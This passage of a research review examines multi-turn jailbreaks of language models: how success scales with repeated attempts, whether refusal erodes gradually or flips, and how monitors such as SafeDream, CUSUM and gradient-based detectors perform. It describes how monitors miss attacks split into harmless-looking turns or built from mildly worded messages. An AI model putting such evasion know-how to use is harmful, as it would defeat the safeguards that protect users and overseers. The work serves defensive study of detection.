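| 1 | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The hazard in this example is 50% at the first attempt, 33% at the second and about 1% at the hundredth, even though each request's p stays fixed. In general, a power law with exponent b has a hazard of about b/k at attempt k, when k is large.

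Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues tested the explanation on 159 harmful requests to models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The curves for individual requests were exponential, as predicted, and the averages followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average improved faster than any power law. Every request succeeded on that model within the available attempts, so it had none of the extremely resistant requests needed to produce a power law.

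### A true power law and an apparent one

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so its local exponent (the slope at a given number of attempts) should settle at a constant. In the example above, it is 0.67 at two attempts, 0.91 at ten and 0.99 at 100. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured the slope over up to 10,000 attempts per request and found no plateau. The slope rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at some point between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

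Biroli explains the drift with a trap model from the physics of glasses. Each request has a barrier E, and the average chance of success per attempt is e^(−E). The barriers are roughly normally distributed across requests, with standard deviation σ. Requests with extremely small chances are then rarer than any power law would require, so the slope keeps growing, eventually in proportion to log(k)/σ², though the curve can still look straight over a limited range.

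With a finite set of requests, the curve must also end as an exponential, because after enough attempts only the hardest request matters, and its own curve is exponential. Biroli tested this with random subsets of different sizes, drawn from 400 requests. The break from the smooth curve came later in larger subsets, as expected if it depends on the hardest request in the set rather than on a change in the model's behaviour.

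*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports a real crossover from a power law to an exponential under stronger attacks. In its formula, the share of requests left is proportional to k^(−ν)·e^(−μk), where μ is above zero if even the safest request has some minimum chance of succeeding. This is true of any finite set in which every request can eventually succeed, so the dispute over the crossover is about whether μ stays above zero as researchers add more requests. Biroli's subsets suggest that it doesn't for one kind of varied attempt, but a stronger attack could still raise the minimum for every request.

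The trap model also made better forecasts than the beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use, which implies a true power law. Fitted on at most 100 attempts, the trap model predicted the share of requests left after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two small Qwen models. The beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and nearly 2. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent on these models, but the main results come from a single set of harmful requests and open models of at most 9 billion parameters.

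The cut-off matters here too. One judge labelled 4.4% of a set of replies unsafe, and a stricter judge labelled 0.3% of them unsafe. Human auditors agreed with 14% of the first judge's unsafe labels and 79% of the second's. On the smaller Qwen model, the hardest request took over after about 100 attempts when the first judge scored the replies. With the stricter judge, the predicted number is about 20,000.

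Requests that never succeed have to stay in the analysis as censored observations, where all we know is that success would have taken more attempts than were made. Leaving out requests with too few successes to fit individually lowered the average barrier for Llama-3.1-8B from 2.75 to 2.05, which corresponds to raising the typical chance of success per attempt from about 6% to about 13%.

### An experiment that could separate the views

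To tell gradual erosion, a threshold and repeated attempts apart, a study could extend the resampling test for two peaks, which repeats one request after every turn of a saved conversation:

1. Choose the requests and conversations in advance, including conversations in which no attack succeeded.
2. Draw 50 replies after every turn, and leave them out of the saved conversation. A compliant reply then never ends a conversation, so selection cannot change the set from turn to turn.
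3. Record the raw judge score of every reply, and read the log-odds of compliance from the model's output probabilities.
4. Repeat the procedure with neutral turns of the same length, to separate the effect of content from that of length.
5. Publish the results for each conversation as well as the average.

With 100 conversations of ten turns, step 2 takes 50,000 replies, fewer than the roughly 70,000 that Larsen drew. The three views predict different results:

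| View | Log-odds of compliance over one conversation | When the researcher adds the most influential turn in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion | Rise over several turns | Rise a little with most pieces |
| Threshold | Stay low, then jump past zero within a turn | Jump at a single piece |
| Repeated attempts | Stay level | Stay level |

A researcher can summarise many conversations without blurring their switches by lining up each one at its own crossover point instead of by turn number. If the same replies are used to locate the crossover and to draw the curve, chance alone would create a jump. For example, if every reply has a 20% chance of compliance and the researcher samples one reply per turn, lining up the conversations at their first compliant reply will produce a curve that is 0% before that turn and 100% at it. To avoid this, the researcher can use half of the replies at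 each turn to find the crossover and the other half to draw the curve.

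## Detecting an attack before it succeeds

How much warning a defender can get depends on whether refusal erodes gradually or flips abruptly. Suppose a monitor reads a model's log-odds of compliance just before each reply and raises an alarm when the chance of compliance reaches 10%. In two invented cases, the log-odds are −6 before the conversation begins. In the first, they rise by 1 each turn, and in the second, they stay at −6 until turn 6, when they jump to +2.

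| Turn | Erosion: log-odds | Chance of compliance | Chance that refusal has already failed | Jump: log-odds | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 0% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.7% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.5% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 7% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | 18% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 40% | +2 | 88% |

With erosion, the alarm sounds at turn 4, when there is a 7% chance that refusal has already failed. If nobody intervened, the first compliant reply would come at turn 5.7 on average, about 1.7 turns after the alarm. With the jump, the alarm sounds at turn 6, when the harmful reply is due. The provider can still withhold that reply but gets no earlier warning. Lowering the alarm level to 1% makes the alarm sound two turns earlier with erosion but no earlier with the jump.

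If the repeated-attempts view is right, there is no trend to detect. When the chance of compliance is 5% at every turn, the alarm set at 10% never goes off, yet the model has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 turns. The useful signals are how many harmful requests the user has made and what they were trying to get. If the provider cuts the user off after three such requests, that chance falls to 14%, but only if the count carries over to new conversations.

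*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) comes closest to this approach. It treats incoming prompts as independent draws from one source of attacks until the attacker switches to another, and combines evidence from successive prompts. However, its method is designed to detect attacks from a source missing from its calibration data, not to predict when refusal will fail.

### What a monitor can measure

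A single reply per turn gives a monitor very little information before the attack succeeds. In the erosion case, the model refuses five times in a row 60% of the time, compared with 99% if its log-odds of complying stayed at −6. Five refusals are therefore slight evidence that the conversation is safe, even when the model is close to complying. Partial answers could give more warning if they become common near the crossover point, but nobody has established that they do.

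Sampling extra replies that the user never receives would help detect an attack before it succeeds. At turn 3 of the erosion case, 20 such replies would include at least one compliant reply 62% of the time. This sampling takes a lot of compute, and reading the log-odds from the model's output probabilities would take less and be more precise. Internal signals such as the refusal projection need no extra replies either, but using them requires access to the model's activations.

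A user's messages can change before the model's behavior does. In an escalating conversation, the requests grow more sensitive whether the model's refusal erodes or flips, so a monitor that tracks them could give early warning even of an abrupt flip. But it could also flag harmless conversations, because students, novelists and security engineers also move from general questions to specific ones.

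### Detection lead

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, introduced a measure of early warning. Three safety classifiers judge each reply without its history, and the compliance point c is the first turn at which at least two of them call the reply harmful. If the first alarm comes at turn t, then

detection lead = c − t

A lead of 1 means that the alarm came one turn before the compliance point. A negative lead means that it came too late.

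Their detector, also called SafeDream, works as follows:

1. Before each reply, it takes the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at one layer and projects them onto five directions related to refusal. A small network adds 64 further features.
2. A second network converts the features into a risk score between 0 and 1, which is then expressed as log-odds, Λ.
3. A method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) adds up how far Λ exceeds a baseline κ, its average in harmless conversations. The running total is G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ), and an alarm sounds when it reaches a set level.
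4. When the total is near that level, SafeDream simulates eight continuations in which the user attacks and eight in which the user is harmless, each three turns long. If the attacks raise the total much more than the harmless continuations do, the alarm sounds early.

With a baseline of −6 and an alarm level of 6, CUSUM adds 1, 2 and 3 over the first three turns of the invented erosion case. The total reaches 6 at turn 3 and triggers the alarm one turn earlier than before. In the invented jump case, the total stays at zero until turn 6. Adding up evidence over turns can bring the alarm forward only if some evidence appears before the switch, so this part of SafeDream relies on gradual erosion.

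Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three collections of multi-turn attacks. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns.

| Test set | Average detection lead | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 turns | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 turns | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 turns | 89.7% | 8.0% |

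Five guard models that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.89 and −0.07. Yan and colleagues also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to resist attacks, counting each version's first refusal as an alarm. These versions had leads of 0.23 to 0.55.

SafeDream's lead, the number of turns by which its alarm precedes the model's compliance, depends heavily on how compliance is defined. On XGuard-Train, where conversations average about five turns, the alarm comes an average of 1.54 turns before compliance if all three classifiers must label the reply harmful, but 1.53 turns after it if one is enough. So by the time of a typical alarm, at least one classifier had already labeled an earlier reply harmful. That classifier may have been oversensitive, or the model may have given some harmful help before the official compliance point.

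An average lead also doesn't show how the leads are distributed. An average of 1.1 could mean that nearly every alarm comes one turn early, or that half come two turns early and the rest come with the harmful reply. The formula has no rule for counting the 8% to 11% of attacks that SafeDream missed, which have no alarm turn.

About half of SafeDream's early-warning lead comes from simulating what an attacker would do next. Without these simulated continuations, the lead on XGuard-Train fell to 0.53 turns and the share of harmless conversations flagged rose to 10.2%. CUSUM mainly reduces false alarms. Without it, the lead rose to 1.49 turns, but SafeDream flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations.

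It is less clear whether the model's refusal was eroding in these conversations. Yan and colleagues measured detection quality by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their full turn-to-turn model reached 0.908, which fell to 0.633 when they shuffled the turns. A network that judged each turn separately reached 0.517.

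That last figure is surprising if refusal erodes gradually. The activations before a late reply depend on the whole conversation so far, so if the log-odds of compliance had been rising, the late turns should have been detectable on their own. But in another test, the researchers removed the turn-to-turn model, which they say reduces SafeDream to judging single turns, and it still detected 83.0% of attacks and flagged 9.8% of harmless conversations. These results are hard to reconcile. Publishing the risk scores for each turn, aligned at the compliance point, would show whether risk climbs over several turns or rises all at once.

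### When there is nothing to add up

CUSUM is mathematically guaranteed to detect an attack quickly only if the average evidence per turn is below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested whether attacks meet this condition, using six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their CUSUM monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of successful attacks. They explain that an attacker can split a harmful goal into turns that each look harmless, which leaves almost no evidence to add up.

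The published framework behind the monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested doesn't specify how to combine evidence from different turns, so they added CUSUM as the most favourable choice. Their result can't be fairly compared directly with SafeDream's because the models and attacks were different. But SafeDream used the same summing rule and detected about nine attacks in ten, which suggests that the quality of the evidence from each turn matters more than the rule for adding it up.

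SafeDream does not fully meet the condition either. Its baseline is the average for harmless conversations, so the expected evidence per turn in such conversations is zero instead of negative. Since the total cannot fall below zero, chance fluctuations will push it past any alarm level if a harmless conversation goes on long enough. This hardly matters over five turns but could over a hundred. Raising the baseline would solve the problem but delay alarms.

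A monitor could instead compare a conversation with its own beginning, but gradual erosion makes this difficult. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied a decline in reasoning, not refusal, that began at the first turn, so the turns meant to define normal behaviour already included it. In one analysis, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes at a 5% false-alarm rate. If refusal also weakens from the first turn, the baseline has to come from other conversations, as SafeDream's does.

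### Judging the conversation as a whole

A detector can also learn what attacks look like without assuming anything about how refusal fails. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) describe such a detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. One network summarises each turn separately, and a second compares the summaries and can return to particular words in any turn. This avoids the computation needed to process a long conversation as one text. The detector uses at most the latest 24 turns.

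The detector's training data contain 98,626 conversations, roughly half of them attacks. The attacks include slow escalation over 6 to 34 turns, a single malicious message in an otherwise harmless conversation, and repeated rewording after refusals. This range includes user behaviour that fits each of the three views. The detector tracks the conversation's text and does not measure the target model's tendency to refuse.

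On a separate set of 14,038 conversations, with an average of 9.3 turns, the results were:

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same turn summaries, simply averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

The gap between the first two rows shows that averaging the turns loses information about how they relate to each other. But these results are for recognising attacks, and the main experiments don't report how long before an attack succeeds the detector can flag it. Hu and colleagues remove the final reply before classifying a conversation, so the detector can't use it as evidence. In their training data, though, a conversation counts as an attack if any of the model's replies contains harmful content, and earlier harmful replies can remain in the text. Some of the detected attacks may therefore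 have succeeded several turns before the detector judged them.

Hu and colleagues define an early-alert time as the first turn at which the risk score crosses the threshold. If they reported it alongside the turn of the first harmful reply, their detector could be compared with SafeDream. They would also have to measure the false-alarm rate again, because the 2.8% figure is based on one decision per conversation. Deciding after every turn gives a harmless conversation more chances to trigger an alarm.

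Two other detectors follow the direction of a conversation more explicitly. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) used a recurrent network, which updates a stored summary after each turn. The network reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two guard models that treat turns as separate events. (F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.) The design assumes that the user's intent drifts gradually, but it doesn't require the model's refusal to weaken gradually.

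Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, represented each conversation as a path through a space of meanings and used the path's shape to predict attacks. Their first classifiers were almost perfect, but largely because the features included the number of turns. Attacks in a test set can easily differ in length from harmless conversations, and the final length isn't known during a conversation. Using only the opening turns, they still predicted attacks better than chance. Other detectors that use whole conversations also need to be tested on the opening turns alone.

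How early a detector could raise an alarm also depends on when evidence of the coming failure appears. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in customer service, persuasion and AI agent tasks, none of which were attacks. Three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the conversation.

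Baidya and colleagues also found that a simple predictor trained on partial conversations raised its estimate early but had lower peak accuracy than one that looked for telling turns, which responded later. Their final system combines the two and has a setting that trades accuracy for earlier alarms. The purpose of an attack may become apparent sooner than the signs of an ordinary failure. If it doesn't, a better detector will mostly make late alarms more reliable.

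### Real harmless conversations are harder

SafeDream's harmless conversations came from GPT-4o, and a test of a different detector shows why that matters. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) adapts GradSafe, a method for single prompts. GradSafe adds a compliant opening such as "Sure" after the prompt and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to have gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by the cosine between its gradient and that direction.

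For conversations, Sheta and Masoudi scored groups of one to seven consecutive user messages and kept the highest score, and they also scored all the user's messages together. Keeping the highest score relies on one part of the conversation revealing the attack, as we would expect if refusal gave way at a threshold or the attack were a series of separate attempts. Scoring all the messages together makes more sense if the evidence is spread over many turns. Neither method includes the model's replies.

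One test ran Llama-3.1-8B on 537 attacks written by people. The harmless conversations were either 183 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro or 2,000 drawn from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that falsely flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

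The synthetic conversations were mostly short exchanges about subjects such as cooking and travel. SafeDream's conversations were on the same topics as the attacks, so its false-alarm rate may hold up better on real conversations, but this has not been tested.

Extra context also made the gradient signal weaker on Llama:

| User messages scored together | AUC, attacks written by people | AUC, successful automated escalation |
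|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Sheta and Masoudi attribute the decline in the second column to dilution, because harmless messages add gradients that point in other directions. Even the best setting detected only 51% of these attacks when allowed to flag 10% of harmless conversations.

The last column comes from 149 conversations in which Russinovich and colleagues' automated escalation method succeeded. The detector scored most of them lower than ordinary conversations. Sheta and Masoudi point out that the user's messages in such an attack can be formal and mild, while the harmful content appears in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't use.

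Conversation length may explain part of this result. The escalating conversations had three user messages on average, and many of the WildChat conversations were longer. A longer conversation has more groups of messages, so its highest score tends to be higher by chance. This can't be the whole explanation, because scoring all the messages together gave an equally poor result, and that method doesn't pick the highest of several scores. Comparing the attacks only with harmless conversations of the same length would show how much length contributes.

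On Qwen2.5-7B, even the attacks written by people were almost indistinguishable from harmless conversations, with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.59. Scoring all the messages together worked best on this model, so dilution doesn't happen in every model. The results show that a detector can fail on the attacks that build up context most deliberately, but they can't show whether refusal erodes or flips.

### Low refusal signals in harmless conversations

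Li, Zhang and colleagues warn against raising an alarm whenever the refusal projection is low, because it is also low in harmless technical and creative conversations. Although the projection measures something that causes refusal, and so might seem a more direct signal, a low value can't distinguish a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests from one that has received none.

They propose a defence in two stages. The first would look for the opening of an attack, which in their conversations combines a professional role with a mildly worded request in the first turn or two. The second would monitor two signals over later turns and raise an alarm only if both appear:

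- The refusal projection keeps falling.
- The model's activations become more and more closely tied to the assigned role.

Li and colleagues say that this combination is absent from harmless conversations, but they did not test it as a detector. They do not report how early it would detect an attack, how often it would raise false alarms, or how it performs on harmless role-play, where false alarms are most likely. If each signal appeared in 20% of harmless conversations independently of the other, both would appear in only 4%. But if the signals tend to appear together, as they easily could when a writer asks a model to play a doctor, both could appear in close to 20%.

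The paper's own measurements also show limits to what the proposal could achieve. Nearly all of the fall in the refusal projection had happened by the end of the first turn, so a monitor that waited for a continued decline would lose most of its warning time. When the researchers removed the role from their conversations, about 76% of requests still led to a failure, so a monitor that depends on a role would miss many attacks.

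SafeDream offers some indirect support for using more than one signal. Its five refusal-related directions gave better results than fewer directions, including the single refusal direction. When Yan and colleagues removed the projections onto these directions, false alarms on XGuard-Train rose from 7.9% to 15.5%. But these experiments compare ways of measuring refusal and don't test whether a link to an assigned role would help.

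### Rising uncertainty as a warning

In some systems, fluctuations grow before a sudden change. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains this by the system's slower return to its usual state. Suppose that x is the distance from that state, and that at each step a fraction α of x remains and random noise with variance s² is added:

x(t+1) = α · x(t) + noise

The variance of x then settles at s² / (1 − α²). This is 1.3 times s² when α is 0.5, 5.3 times when α is 0.9, and 50 times when α is 0.99. The correlation between successive values is α, so both the variance and this correlation rise as recovery slows.

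The simplest measure of uncertainty about refusal is how evenly the model's probability is split between refusing and complying. This measure is highest at the crossover point, and models do give mixed replies to the same request near that point. But it depends only on the probability of compliance, so anyone who can calculate it already has the log-odds. It also has the same value at 12% compliance as at 88%. In the jump case above, it would stay close to zero until turn 6.

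Slower recovery would be a separate signal that could in principle warn of a threshold while the refusal probability still looked safe. Nobody appears to have shown this for refusal, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would work in a conversation. One is that a conversation provides little data. With ten independent measurements, the standard error of an estimated variance is almost half the variance itself, and successive turns are not independent.

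The theory also assumes conditions that an attack may not meet. According to *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, the standard account requires that the system rests at a fixed state, that the slowing is visible in what is measured, and that the change happens because that state loses its stability. A user who pushes in one direction at every turn gives the model no fixed state to return to. If, as the repeated-attempts view holds, each attempt has the same chance of getting past refusal, nothing loses stability and no slowing should occur.

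Evidence from other fields is mixed. According to the same paper, systems can change without any warning, and correlated noise can imitate the signal. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems in which variance and correlation fall before the change. Some searches have found no signal, as the title of *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) states.

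Researchers have used uncertainty to detect attacks, but they tracked it across words instead of turns. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the unpredictability of each successive token in a prompt to find computer-optimised text. This measures uncertainty about the user's wording, which may be unrelated to how close the model is to complying. *TERM* (2026) monitors a signal based on uncertainty during the first 32 tokens of a reply. Its main advantage was speed, as its final detection rate was not much higher than that of other methods.

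Monitoring within a reply would be most useful if refusal flips abruptly. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that the activations for successful attacks often look harmless at the end of the prompt and drift towards a harmful region only as the model writes. A monitor could therefore stop the reply partway through, even with a detection lead of zero turns. Detectors like SafeDream, which measure before the reply starts, may miss these attacks.

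### False alarms over many turns

Checking every turn gives a harmless conversation many chances to trigger an alarm. If each turn has a false-alarm rate f and the errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations flagged over n turns is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| False-alarm rate per turn | Flagged over 5 turns | Flagged over 20 turns | Flagged over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
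| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

To flag only 1% of harmless 20-turn conversations, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.05%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a conversation about poisons may trigger false alarms at every turn. If the same 1% of conversations caused all the false alarms, a rate of 1% per turn would flag only 1% of conversations. *TERM* gives some evidence of clustering within replies. One version had a false alarm active at only 1.2% of steps in harmless replies, but its false alarms tended to continue once they had started. The true false-alarm rate for a 20-turn conversation is therefore probably below 18%, by an amount that depends on the detector.

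*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) measured the effect directly, counting a conversation as flagged if any of its turns triggered an alarm. When the detector scored each user message separately, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of attacks. Including the user's earlier messages in each score reduced these figures to 22.0% and 4.2%. A simpler classifier flagged every conversation. Including earlier messages helped here, unlike in the gradient test on Llama, but these percentages could come from as few as 82 harmless conversations.

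Developers can avoid part of the problem by setting the alarm threshold on whole conversations. *TERM* does the equivalent within a reply by choosing a threshold at which at most 5% of harmless training examples raise any alarm over 32 steps. A threshold chosen for 20-turn conversations would still flag too many 100-turn conversations.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are attacks. A detector with the rates Hu and colleagues report would catch 92 of them and flag about 2,800 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 31 would be correct. In their test set, where 42% of the conversations were attacks, 96% of alarms were correct. When attacks are rare, an alarm could justify a slower check by a better judge, but ending the conversation automatically would mostly cut off harmless users.

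A higher alarm threshold reduces these errors, but how much it delays the alarm depends on how refusal fails. If the monitor at the start of this section sounded the alarm at a 50% chance of compliance instead of 10%, the alarm in the erosion case would move from turn 4 to turn 6, and the chance that refusal had already failed by then would rise from 7% to 40%. In the jump case, the alarm would still sound at turn 6.
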